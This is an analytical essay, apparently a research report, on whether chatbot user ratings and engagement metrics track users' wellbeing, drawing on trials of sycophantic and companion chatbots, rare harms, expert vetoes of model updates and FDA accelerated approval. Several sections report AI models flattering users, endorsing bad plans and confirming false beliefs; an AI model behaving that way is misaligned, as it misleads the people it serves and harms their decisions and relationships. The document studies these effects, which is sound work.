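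This is some evidence that a few weeks with a companion chatbot doesn't usually damage people's social lives or cure their loneliness. But the trial was small, with about 90 people in each group. A difference would have to be around 0.4 standard deviations for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is twice the difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not control how people saw it.

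Other trials have found benefits. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on assigned topics or wrote about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot made people happier in the moment than journaling did, especially when the topic was negative. Journaling is a useful comparison because people who want to think through a problem alone might well write about it. But the researchers measured happiness right after each activity, so the result is no better evidence of lasting wellbeing than a good rating would be.

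*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a longer trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, with students at several institutions. Over six weeks, loneliness (coefficient −0.05, p = 0.038) and sense of belonging (0.06, p = 0.030) changed slightly more favorably in the app group than in the control group. Resilience rose in the app group but stayed level in the control group. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the results don't reflect only enthusiastic users. The p-values for loneliness and belonging are close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, and with so many outcomes, one or two such results could arise by chance.

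Students used Flourish 3.49 days a week on average, although the trial required only two. Flourish was designed to help them, and it seems to have done them some good. The trial doesn't show that a general chatbot would have the same effect, or that a version of Flourish that students used more would help them more.

### Heavy users and reverse causation

Companies can easily compare their heavy and light users, and such comparisons usually find worse outcomes among heavy users. In Fang and colleagues' study with OpenAI, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier after four weeks, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores but did not randomly assign how long they used ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum.

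Reverse causation could produce this pattern, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more often. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness and 20 of its 100 users are lonely. If 10 of the lonely users and 8 of the others use it heavily, then 10 of the 18 heavy users are lonely (56%), compared with 10 of the 82 light users (12%). The chatbot could look harmful even if it helped. If it relieved the loneliness of 2 heavy users, 44% of heavy users would still be lonely, compared with 12% of light users.

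In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it at the follow-up, and tended to still use it intensively. But early use had no direct association with later wellbeing after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start and use at the follow-up.

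People who were using the chatbot heavily at the follow-up had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to heavy users spending less time with others in person. The data fit that explanation, but causation could also run the other way, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who lost a partner or moved to a new city during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to the chatbot more. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

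A company can't infer from comparisons between heavy and light users that an update that increases use will make users lonelier, or that reducing use will help them. Trials that randomly assigned people a chatbot or a particular version of one found much weaker effects on wellbeing than these comparisons might suggest. The trials also lasted much less than a year, so the difference might be due to their shorter length as well as to reverse causation in the comparisons.

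### How users rate conversations that mislead them

Real conversations can show whether users rate a chatbot lower when it leads them astray. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could disempower the user, such as those in which the model confirms a false belief, makes a moral judgment on the user's behalf, or writes a personal message that the user sends unchanged.

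Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential for disempowerment. But users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential than to others. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that the user had acted on the model's judgment or sent a message it had written, which users sometimes regretted. Ratings stayed high when the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

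This suggests that ratings can reflect a harm users come to recognize, at least if they return to the same conversation to rate it. Users who still believe something false have no reason to complain. The study is limited because a classifier judged the conversations from text alone and most users never rate anything. Users who welcomed being told what to do may also have been more inclined to leave a thumbs-up for other reasons. Still, the study is evidence from a real product that a preference metric can favor the kind of replies a company would want to reduce.

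### Why averages hide rare harm

The most serious reported harms, such as delusions and suicide, affect very few of a chatbot's users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures come from automated searches of conversations. They are not diagnoses, and they do not measure how many people the chatbot made worse.

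A change in numbers like these would barely affect an average over all users. Suppose an update raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.10%, and each additional person loses a full standard deviation of wellbeing. Average wellbeing would fall by 0.0003 standard deviations. An A/B test would need about 174 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

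Counting the affected people is far more efficient. If p₁ is the rate with the old version and p₂ the rate with the new one, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.0007 and 0.0010, n is about 148,000 per group, so about 104 people would be affected in one group and about 148 in the other.

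A company with hundreds of millions of users can run such a test, but a small company can't. The test works only if the company records the harm. If its classifier misses half of the cases in both groups, the recorded rates are 0.035% and 0.05%, and each group needs about 296,000 users. If the classifier catches every case but also wrongly flags one in a thousand unaffected users, each group needs about 320,000. No sample is large enough if the harm appears after the test ends, or if the person stops using the chatbot before anyone notices the harm.

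Academic trials are much too small to detect rare, serious harms. The seven randomized studies above that compared chatbot versions over time or tested personal advice, sycophancy and companionship had about 10,000 participants in all. At a rate of 0.07%, about seven of them would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whichever version they used. These trials could therefore find no average harm even if a chatbot seriously harmed a few people.

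Besides averages, Luettgau and colleagues counted people whose depression or anxiety score crossed a clinical threshold or worsened by a meaningful amount. They found rates of about 6 to 8% in every group, with no sign of a difference between the advice and hobby conversations. But if their nine groups were about equal in size, the hobby group had only some 250 people. With that many, the comparison had a good chance of detecting a rise from 7% to about 12%, which would be a very large effect for one conversation, but it could have missed a smaller rise. The researchers also used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one. The filter was the right thing to use in an experiment, but the result may not apply to a chatbot without one.

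Less serious harms can affect more people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that the effects of sycophancy in their main trial were concentrated among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. An update could therefore make ordinary users slightly less satisfied with their friends while also endangering a few vulnerable people. A large enough survey of average wellbeing might detect the first effect, but detecting the second requires counting the serious cases.

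### Where the experiments agree and disagree

Five of the trials allow a comparison between what people liked, followed or used and how they fared afterward.

| Change to the chatbot | What people liked, followed or used | How people fared |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic instead of critical (Cheng and colleagues) | higher ratings and intention to return | less willing to repair a quarrel |
| Sycophantic instead of neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | more helpful, more understanding | less satisfied with social life, same mood |
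| Warm instead of cold (Kirk and colleagues) | more engaging and likeable | no detectable difference |
| Personalized instead of impersonal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | more people followed it | slightly better |
| Engaging voice instead of text (Fang and colleagues) | more minutes a day | slightly less lonely, after adjusting for time |

People sometimes fared better with the preferred version and sometimes worse, so preference did not reliably indicate which version was better for them. The comparisons are too few and too different to estimate a trial-level association between preference and outcomes. Even 20 more trials like these might not be enough, because most effects on broad wellbeing are so close to zero that chance would account for much of the variation between them.

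The two worst results come from making a model more sycophantic, while the two favorable ones come from changing what the model knew or how it sounded. This fits the view that a surrogate's validity depends on the class of treatment. Higher ratings may be a good sign when a model has gained access to relevant facts about the user, but a bad sign when it has become more agreeable. With so few studies of each type, this is only a reasonable hypothesis.

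The trials also found that people who discussed personal topics with a chatbot did worse on some measures of wellbeing than people who discussed other things. In the British advice trial, people who discussed their own problems had lower wellbeing right after the conversation than those who discussed lighter or less personal subjects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month on emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In the study with OpenAI, personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones but also less dependent on the chatbot. The journaling experiment is compatible with these results because it compared two ways of dealing with the same topic. A chatbot may be better than a journal for thinking about a problem, even if talking about hobbies is more cheerful than either.

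Results on personalization are mixed. It slightly improved wellbeing after one conversation about advice, but in the four-week trial the chatbot's memory of past conversations had no effect on emotional or social health. Akbulut and colleagues found that the two kinds of personalization they tested could affect users differently, for example in how much people told the model about themselves. A company may therefore be unable to rely on results from one form of personalization when it releases another.

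### Which uses the studies cover

Nearly all of this evidence concerns personal advice and companionship. Cheng, Ibrahim, Luettgau, Akbulut and their colleagues studied advice. Studies by Guingrich and Graziano and by Zhang and colleagues examined companion chatbots. Studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues examined general models in conversations ranging from emotional to impersonal.

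None of the trials tested whether programmers are better off with the coding assistant they prefer. For factual questions, the closest evidence comes from the impersonal conversations in the study with OpenAI and the political conversations in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but neither study measured whether people came away better informed. The results give no reason to distrust a programmer's preference for code that runs, or to assume that users can tell a correct factual answer from a wrong one stated confidently.

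The trials are also limited by the models they used. Four of the five in the table used GPT-4o, and the fifth used Meta's freely available Llama 3.1. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did in 2025. OpenAI has since reported much less sycophancy in its newer models, so a current model and its next update probably differ less than the versions compared in these experiments. The effects on users would then probably be smaller too, and harder to detect.

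## What it costs to overrule metrics with expert judgment

Experiments rarely show whether an update leaves people better off, so a company might let experienced staff block a version that did well on its metrics. OpenAI promised to do this after testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 proved right. But experts with a veto will also block some good updates, and decades of research suggest that people overrule formulas too often.

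### Evidence against relying on judgment

Predictions about people can be clinical, where an expert judges the available information, or mechanical, where a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behavior that compared the two methods. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%.

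In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl cite 136 studies on a wide range of subjects and conclude that mechanical prediction almost always does at least as well as human judgment. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The advantage is modest, and the two methods often tie. Even when they tie, the formula is preferable because it is cheaper to use and always gives the same answer to the same data.

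*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines what happens when people overrule a score. It uses records from 15 firms hiring for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call center work. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on an online questionnaire. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. Turnover was a serious problem, with the typical worker leaving after 99 days. After a location introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

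The 445 managers in the study often made exceptions, hiring a lower-rated applicant while passing over a higher-rated one. On average, they made 22% of the exceptions possible with their applicants. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job stays about 6% shorter. At the firms that also recorded output per hour, workers hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

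The study did not randomly assign managers different amounts of discretion. The records also omit job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because higher-rated applicants turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely.

Product teams are also poor at predicting which changes will help. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made the metric worse. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists lower success rates of 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search team.

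People are also bad at guessing the results of particular tests. The Microsoft team described eight A/B tests to colleagues and asked them to guess whether the old version had won, the new version had won, or there was no significant difference. Anyone who got at least six right would win a polo shirt. More than 200 people answered, and none of them got six right. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.7.

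A tester who wants to block an update despite its good metrics is in a similar position to the hiring managers, who presumably also thought they had good reasons.

### When judgment can add information

These studies all measured success by the target outcome or something close to it. The hiring firms wanted workers who stayed, and Hoffman and colleagues measured how long they did. At Microsoft, staff had to predict the metric itself, so a prediction that differed from it counted as an error even if the metric was wrong. A chatbot company that wants to benefit its users has only a doubtful surrogate for that benefit, such as the return rate, so an expert who disagrees with the surrogate may be noticing something it leaves out.

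This is a good reply to the evidence from product teams, because someone who can't predict which design people will click on may still recognize flattery. It is a weaker reply to the hiring study, because the questionnaire was itself a surrogate for how well workers would do. The test's provider had chosen the questions by comparing applicants' answers with their later performance, so the test had the kind of supporting evidence that return rates lack. The study shows that managers did worse when they overruled a good surrogate, but not whether they would also have done worse by overruling a bad one.

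However, experts can be wrong even when the metric is flawed. Most speakers at the 1980s conference on heart drugs favored judging the drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats, the surrogate that later failed. In Hoffman and colleagues' model of hiring, managers make exceptions either because they have extra information or because they are biased or mistaken, and only the extra information improves their hires. This suggests that a company should ask what a tester has noticed that the metrics omit, and whether the tester might just dislike the new tone.

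Testers probably have extra information about how a model behaves, because they read its replies. In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy score, so its testers were the only part of the review likely to notice flattery. But there is little evidence that testers can predict how flattery will affect users over several months. A company therefore has more reason to believe a tester's report that a model praises bad plans than a tester's prediction that it will make users lonely.

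Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began much of the modern debate, accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. A formula might predict well whether someone will go to the movies this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. Similarly, the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought it appropriate for decision-makers at platforms to adjust estimates when they know how a new experiment differs from past ones, as they often do. A chatbot trained on a new reward signal could be such a case. But people see too many exceptions of this kind, as the hiring managers seem to have done.

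A good A/B result is also less certain than it looks. If a share s of a team's ideas really work, and its experiments have an 80% chance of detecting one that does, then

share of significant improvements that are false = 0.025(1 − s) ÷ [0.025(1 − s) + 0.8s]

An idea with no effect has a 0.025 chance of looking like a significant improvement. The share of significant improvements that are false is therefore about 6% at Microsoft's success rate of one third, but 26% at the 8% rate of Airbnb's search team. If the experiments are so small that they detect only 20% of real improvements, the Airbnb team's share rises to 59%. When testers distrust an update that has narrowly won a small experiment, the company can repeat the experiment before deciding whether to trust the result or the testers. This would help only with chance errors, since a model that flatters users could win the second experiment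 too.

### Why false vetoes go uncounted

A blocked update produces no further data. If the update was good, users never learn what they missed, and the tester who objected appears to have been careful. A company that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to overestimate how often its testers are right.

Most known cases involve an objection that somebody later ignored. At Amazon, the engineer Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on the contents of a shopper's cart. Kohavi and colleagues report that a senior vice president thought this would distract people from paying, and that Linden was told to stop working on it. He tested it anyway, and it proved highly beneficial. Giving an idea low priority can have the same effect as vetoing it. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) describe a proposal to change how Bing displayed advertising headlines, which sat untouched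 for more than six months until an engineer ran an A/B test. The change raised revenue by 12%.

The hiring study contains a partial count of false vetoes, because managers sometimes passed over an applicant and then hired that person in a later month. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. The count leaves out applicants the firm never hired.

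Even a correct veto can leave some users worse off. Lambert asks whether the withdrawn GPT-4o update might have been a far better assistant for most conversations and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. No one has published data that would show whether it was. If so, people who wanted help with a spreadsheet lost a better assistant when OpenAI withdrew the update, although the company was still right to withdraw it.

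A company could count its false vetoes by keeping each blocked version and a record of the objection to it. Independent raters could later check whether the version had the alleged fault, without exposing users to it. For versions blocked over minor objections, such as a dislike of the tone, the company could also test a random sample on a small group of volunteers.

About 20 objections with known outcomes would usually be enough to distinguish testers who are right 47% of the time from testers who are right 18% of the time. But a company couldn't responsibly give users a version that testers think might encourage self-harm just to find out whether they're right, so it would learn least about objections to the most dangerous faults.

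### How to make objections more reliable

A company can include human impressions in a formula. Grove and Meehl's argument concerns how to combine information, and the data they had in mind include interviewers' ratings. A company could therefore have testers rate each model for flattery, honesty and pushiness, then combine the ratings by a fixed rule. The testers' impressions would count in every decision, instead of only when someone felt strongly enough to demand a veto.

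Objections are easier to check if testers write them down before they see the A/B results. An objection is useful when the tester names the behavior, gives examples, and says which users it might affect and what evidence would change the tester's mind. A manager can design a test for "the model praises business plans that have obvious flaws" but has little to investigate if the tester writes only "the model feels off."

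Testers should also rate the replies separately, without knowing which version wrote them. If the two versions are equally flattering, the chance that at least nine of ten testers will pick the new one as more flattering is about 1%. Agreement among ten people who have already discussed the problem on Slack is much weaker evidence, because they may be repeating one person's opinion.

The company can then run a targeted test. Suppose 10% of the current version's replies are sycophantic and testers suspect that the new version doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, raters would need to score about 200 replies from each version, which might take a small team a day or two. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to only 13%, they would need nearly 1,800 from each. The Copilot engineers did something similar when they turned a fault they had noticed themselves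 into a small set of test cases.

It also helps to decide in advance which result will block the release. Otherwise, managers who have seen an impressive A/B result may find reasons to excuse a bad sycophancy score, and testers who dislike a model may keep looking until they find something wrong with it.

A company that requires precise grounds for overruling metrics could miss faults that nobody can yet describe. Lambert quotes the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right", generally because the company is measuring the wrong thing. The hiring study suggests that "usually" is too strong, but the remark fits the events of April 2025 well. If several testers independently find a model strange but can't say why, the company could give them a few more days to find out before deciding whether to release it.

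Hoffman and colleagues suggest that employers limit discretion in hiring, give more feedback about how hires turned out, and tie pay more closely to results. Feedback would also help testers, who can't improve their judgment if they never learn which objections were right. A strict limit on vetoes seems riskier. It would discourage trivial objections, but a company might use up its vetoes just before a dangerous update arrived.

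### When blocking is worth the cost

Suppose a good update is worth 1 unit of benefit and a bad one does 10 units of harm. Let p be the chance that an objection to the update is correct. On average, releasing it is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

Blocking the update leaves things as they are, which counts as 0. Blocking is therefore better when p, the probability that the update is bad, is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. So a company can be right to block an update that is probably fine. More generally, if a good update gains G and a bad one loses L, blocking is better when p exceeds G ÷ (G + L).

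| Gain from a good update | Cost of a bad update | Block if the chance that the objection is right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |

In the last row, the update might fix a dangerous fault, as OpenAI's October 2025 changes to GPT-5 did for many mental health conversations. Blocking such an update is also risky, so an objection to it needs to be much more convincing.

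These thresholds show how accurate testers have to be. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 10 of every 100 updates with good metrics are bad. Careful and overcautious testers both object to 8 of those 10, but careful testers also object to 9 of the 90 good updates, while overcautious testers object to 36. The table shows the total benefit from all 100 updates.

| Policy | If a bad update costs 10 | If a bad update costs 2 |
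|---|---|---|
| Release everything | −10 | 70 |
| Block whenever careful testers object | 61 | 77 |
| Block whenever overcautious testers object | 34 | 50 |

When the harm from a bad update is set at 10, even the overcautious testers are well worth listening to, although only 18% of their objections are right. When it is set at 2, following them is worse than having no testers. The research on judgment suggests that objections will often be wrong, but it doesn't rule out a veto, because a company can accept wrong objections if the harm prevented by the right ones is large enough.

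The same calculation is easy to abuse. Anyone who puts the possible harm at 1,000 units can justify blocking an update even if that harm has only a 0.1% chance of occurring. Testers or managers should have to justify their estimates of both the harm and its probability. The person defending the launch should have to explain what users would lose by waiting.

A short delay for a targeted test is often better than either releasing or blocking. Suppose the test catches 90% of bad updates and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and the delay and staff time cost 0.05 units. If the company releases whatever passes, the average value is

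0.9 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × p × 10 − 0.05 = 0.85 − 1.9p

If p is 18%, this is worth about 0.5, compared with 0 for blocking and about −1 for releasing. The advantage depends on how good the test is and how much value is lost by delaying.

| Bad updates the test catches | Cost of the delay | Testing is the best choice if p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 2% and 45% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 3% and 14% |
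| 90% | 0.5 | 7% and 21% |

Below these ranges, the company should release the update without the extra test, and above them it should block the update. The range narrows when the test is more likely to miss bad updates, or when delay does more harm, for example because users need the update urgently. The figures are invented, but a two-day test of a few hundred replies would probably resemble the top row. A six-month study of wellbeing would be closer to the bottom row or worse, since at five major updates a year each version lasts only about ten weeks.

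A veto can also be temporary. If the trainers can remove the fault in three weeks and keep the improvements, a mistaken objection only delays those improvements for users by three weeks.

### Who may say that users are wrong

Blocking an update that users prefer can seem paternalistic, since the company's staff are claiming to know better than users what is good for them. OpenAI's employees argued about this in 2020, when they debated whether Replika should have access to the company's models. Replika's users often fell in love with their chatbot companions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger and others thought giving Replika access was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

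OpenAI faced the question again in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users. In October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again.

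The company shouldn't dismiss those complaints. Someone who enjoyed talking with GPT-4o every evening lost something valuable, certainly on a hedonist theory of wellbeing and probably on a desire theory. Testers at an AI company may also have unusual tastes, and a brisk tone that suits an engineer may seem unkind to someone grieving.

But the complaints do not show that GPT-5 was worse for its users overall. They came from people upset enough to complain, as the complaints about flattery had in April. OpenAI also stood to gain from agreeing with them, which makes its appeal to users' freedom less convincing. In October, Turley wrote to all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and his message linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily users.

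Respect for users' choices is a stronger argument for letting them have a warm tone than for letting a model mislead them. People can tell whether a chatbot is warm and decide whether they like it. But someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants an honest answer, so blocking a model that praises bad plans does not override what that person wants.

Releasing whichever version wins the most votes doesn't respect each person's choice either. In the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic model won, but nearly half of people picked another. A company that released the winner to everyone would have ignored their choice. Users also can't consent on behalf of others. If a flattering reply persuades someone not to apologize after a quarrel, it also affects the person they quarreled with.

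Anderson and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by making their proposed wellbeing mode optional. Users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement by citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Someone who picks the coach has asked for criticism.

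The proposal differs from ChatGPT's existing personality settings. Anderson and colleagues argue that a new interface won't be enough if developers still train the underlying model to win immediate approval. They want developers to train and evaluate the mode for longer-term results and to tell users what it is meant to achieve. They also admit that an optional mode can be paternalistic, because its label and menu position influence who chooses it, and they want companies to audit these design choices.

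An optional mode would make some vetoes do less harm, because people who wanted a different style could still choose it. But Anderson and colleagues would keep a default model trained on users' preferences, so a company would still have to decide which updates to give everyone else. People who rely most on reassurance may be the least likely to choose a coaching mode.

To find out whether the mode helps, a company could invite a random group of users to try it and later compare the wellbeing of everyone invited, including those who declined, with that of everyone not invited. Comparing people who choose the mode with people who don't wouldn't be enough, since they probably differ in other ways.

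## Approving first and confirming later

A company that doubts its metrics but does not want to wait for better evidence can release an update provisionally, measure how users fare, and withdraw it if users do badly. The US Food and Drug Administration has done something similar since 1992, under a procedure called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug because the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, and the company then runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug helps patients.

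### How accelerated approval works

The procedure grew out of the AIDS crisis, when people were dying while they waited for trials to finish. The FDA approved two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, because they raised patients' CD4 counts. It then set out a general procedure for serious and life-threatening illnesses in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). One critic objected that the proposal let "belief rather than evidence" support the conclusion that a drug works. The FDA replied that companies would still need well-controlled trials showing an effect on the surrogate, and good reasons to expect that effect to help patients. It conceded that such expectations can be wrong and gave CAST as the most noteworthy example.

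The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". This is a lower standard than validation because the evidence can come from biology or from studies of patients, without any trial-level association. The FDA must also consider how severe and rare the disease is, and whether patients have other treatments.

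Congress strengthened the procedure in late 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval, and it must set the conditions for any required trial by the approval date. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). The FDA can also use a faster process to withdraw approval if a trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently. Even so, the statute lets the FDA choose not to require a follow-up study, as long as it publishes its reasons.

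The detailed rules were still unsettled in 2026. The FDA's main guidance on the reforms dates from December 2024, and *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026) reported in May that no final version had appeared. In June, the agency issued a separate draft on evidence of effectiveness. In that draft, the FDA prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible" and treats surrogates as an alternative, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The law firm thinks this could signal a broader change in the FDA's attitude to accelerated approval.

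### What patients gain from earlier access

Some patients die waiting for proof that an effective drug works. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit accelerated approval with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukemia. Merck says its cancer drug pembrolizumab reached patients about three years sooner than it otherwise would have. The wait can be much longer for preventive treatments. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance* notes that showing their clinical benefit could take decades of follow-up.

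One study estimated that earlier access to cancer drugs gave about 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life, or about three and a half months each. AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 years, depending on the assumptions.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, took cancer drugs during the early-access period. About 45% took a drug for a use in which it extended survival, and together they gained 76,164 years of life, or about 11 months each. Another 17% took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These estimates are approximate because they rely on a simple model of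 survival.

Three uses, two in lung cancer and one in melanoma, accounted for 68% of the years gained. Most of the benefit of early access came from a few excellent drugs, so a regulator who judged the procedure by a typical drug would underestimate its value.

### How often the benefit was confirmed

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. In confirmatory trials, 20 (43%) improved survival or quality of life. Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without showing either benefit. Ten had lost approval, and seven were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

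A 2025 JAMA study by Liu and colleagues covered 50 products for conditions other than cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports its results, which appear here beside all the cancer approvals from the earlier study.

| | Cancer, approved 2013–2023 | Other conditions, approved 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 129 | 50 |
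| Converted to regular approval | 48 | 19 |
| Converted on a clinical outcome | 19 | 9 |
| Converted on a surrogate | 28 | 10 |
| Converted despite a negative trial | 1 | 0 |

In both groups, more than half of the conversions rested on a surrogate. Seven of the 19 products for other conditions used the same endpoint for accelerated approval and for conversion. A second trial of this kind can show that the first result was not a fluke, but it adds no evidence that the surrogate predicts what matters to patients. Conversion also makes better evidence less likely. Cliff says in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA then loses much of its leverage to get further trials finished.

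Of the other 31 non-cancer products, three had lost approval and 28 were awaiting a decision. Many of the 28 were not late, since they had been on sale for a median of 3.7 years and companies typically planned to submit confirmatory results after 4.6 years.

Some of the cancer drugs outside the 43% may still have helped patients, because some trials were unfinished and others let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progressed, which can hide a survival benefit. But a confirmatory trial can also reveal harm that the surrogate did not show. The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed progression, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute its later failure to improve survival partly to deaths caused by the treatment.

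Withdrawals have been slow. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that 30 cancer uses were withdrawn a median of 3.8 years after approval. Much of that time went into running the trials, but there were delays afterward too. In a study described in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), withdrawal came 1 to 47 months after the results. Companies have contested only three withdrawals. Two took 11 and 30 months under the old rules, and the third took seven months under the new ones.

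Confirmatory trials often run late. A government inspector found in 2022 that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were past their original completion date. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

### Aducanumab and the limits of a provisional decision

The FDA's most disputed accelerated approval was in June 2021, for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that clears plaques of the protein beta-amyloid from the brain. Its trials had also measured how patients were doing, and the FDA's advisory committee voted that the evidence did not justify regular approval. The agency then granted accelerated approval based on the drug's effect on the plaques. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, the FDA's statisticians had found no association in the main trials between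 changes in amyloid and changes in patients' condition.

Alzheimer's is fatal and had few treatments, so it was the kind of condition Congress had in mind. But a surrogate is useful because the target outcome is not yet available, and here researchers had already measured that outcome, with unconvincing results. Similarly, a chatbot company that had measured users' wellbeing and found no clear benefit from an update could not reasonably cite a higher return rate as evidence that the update was good for them.

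Three members of the advisory committee resigned. In 1992, the FDA had expected insurers to cover drugs approved this way like any others, but Medicare agreed to cover aducanumab only for patients in approved studies. Biogen, which had first priced the drug at $56,000 a year, announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling it and end the confirmatory trial.

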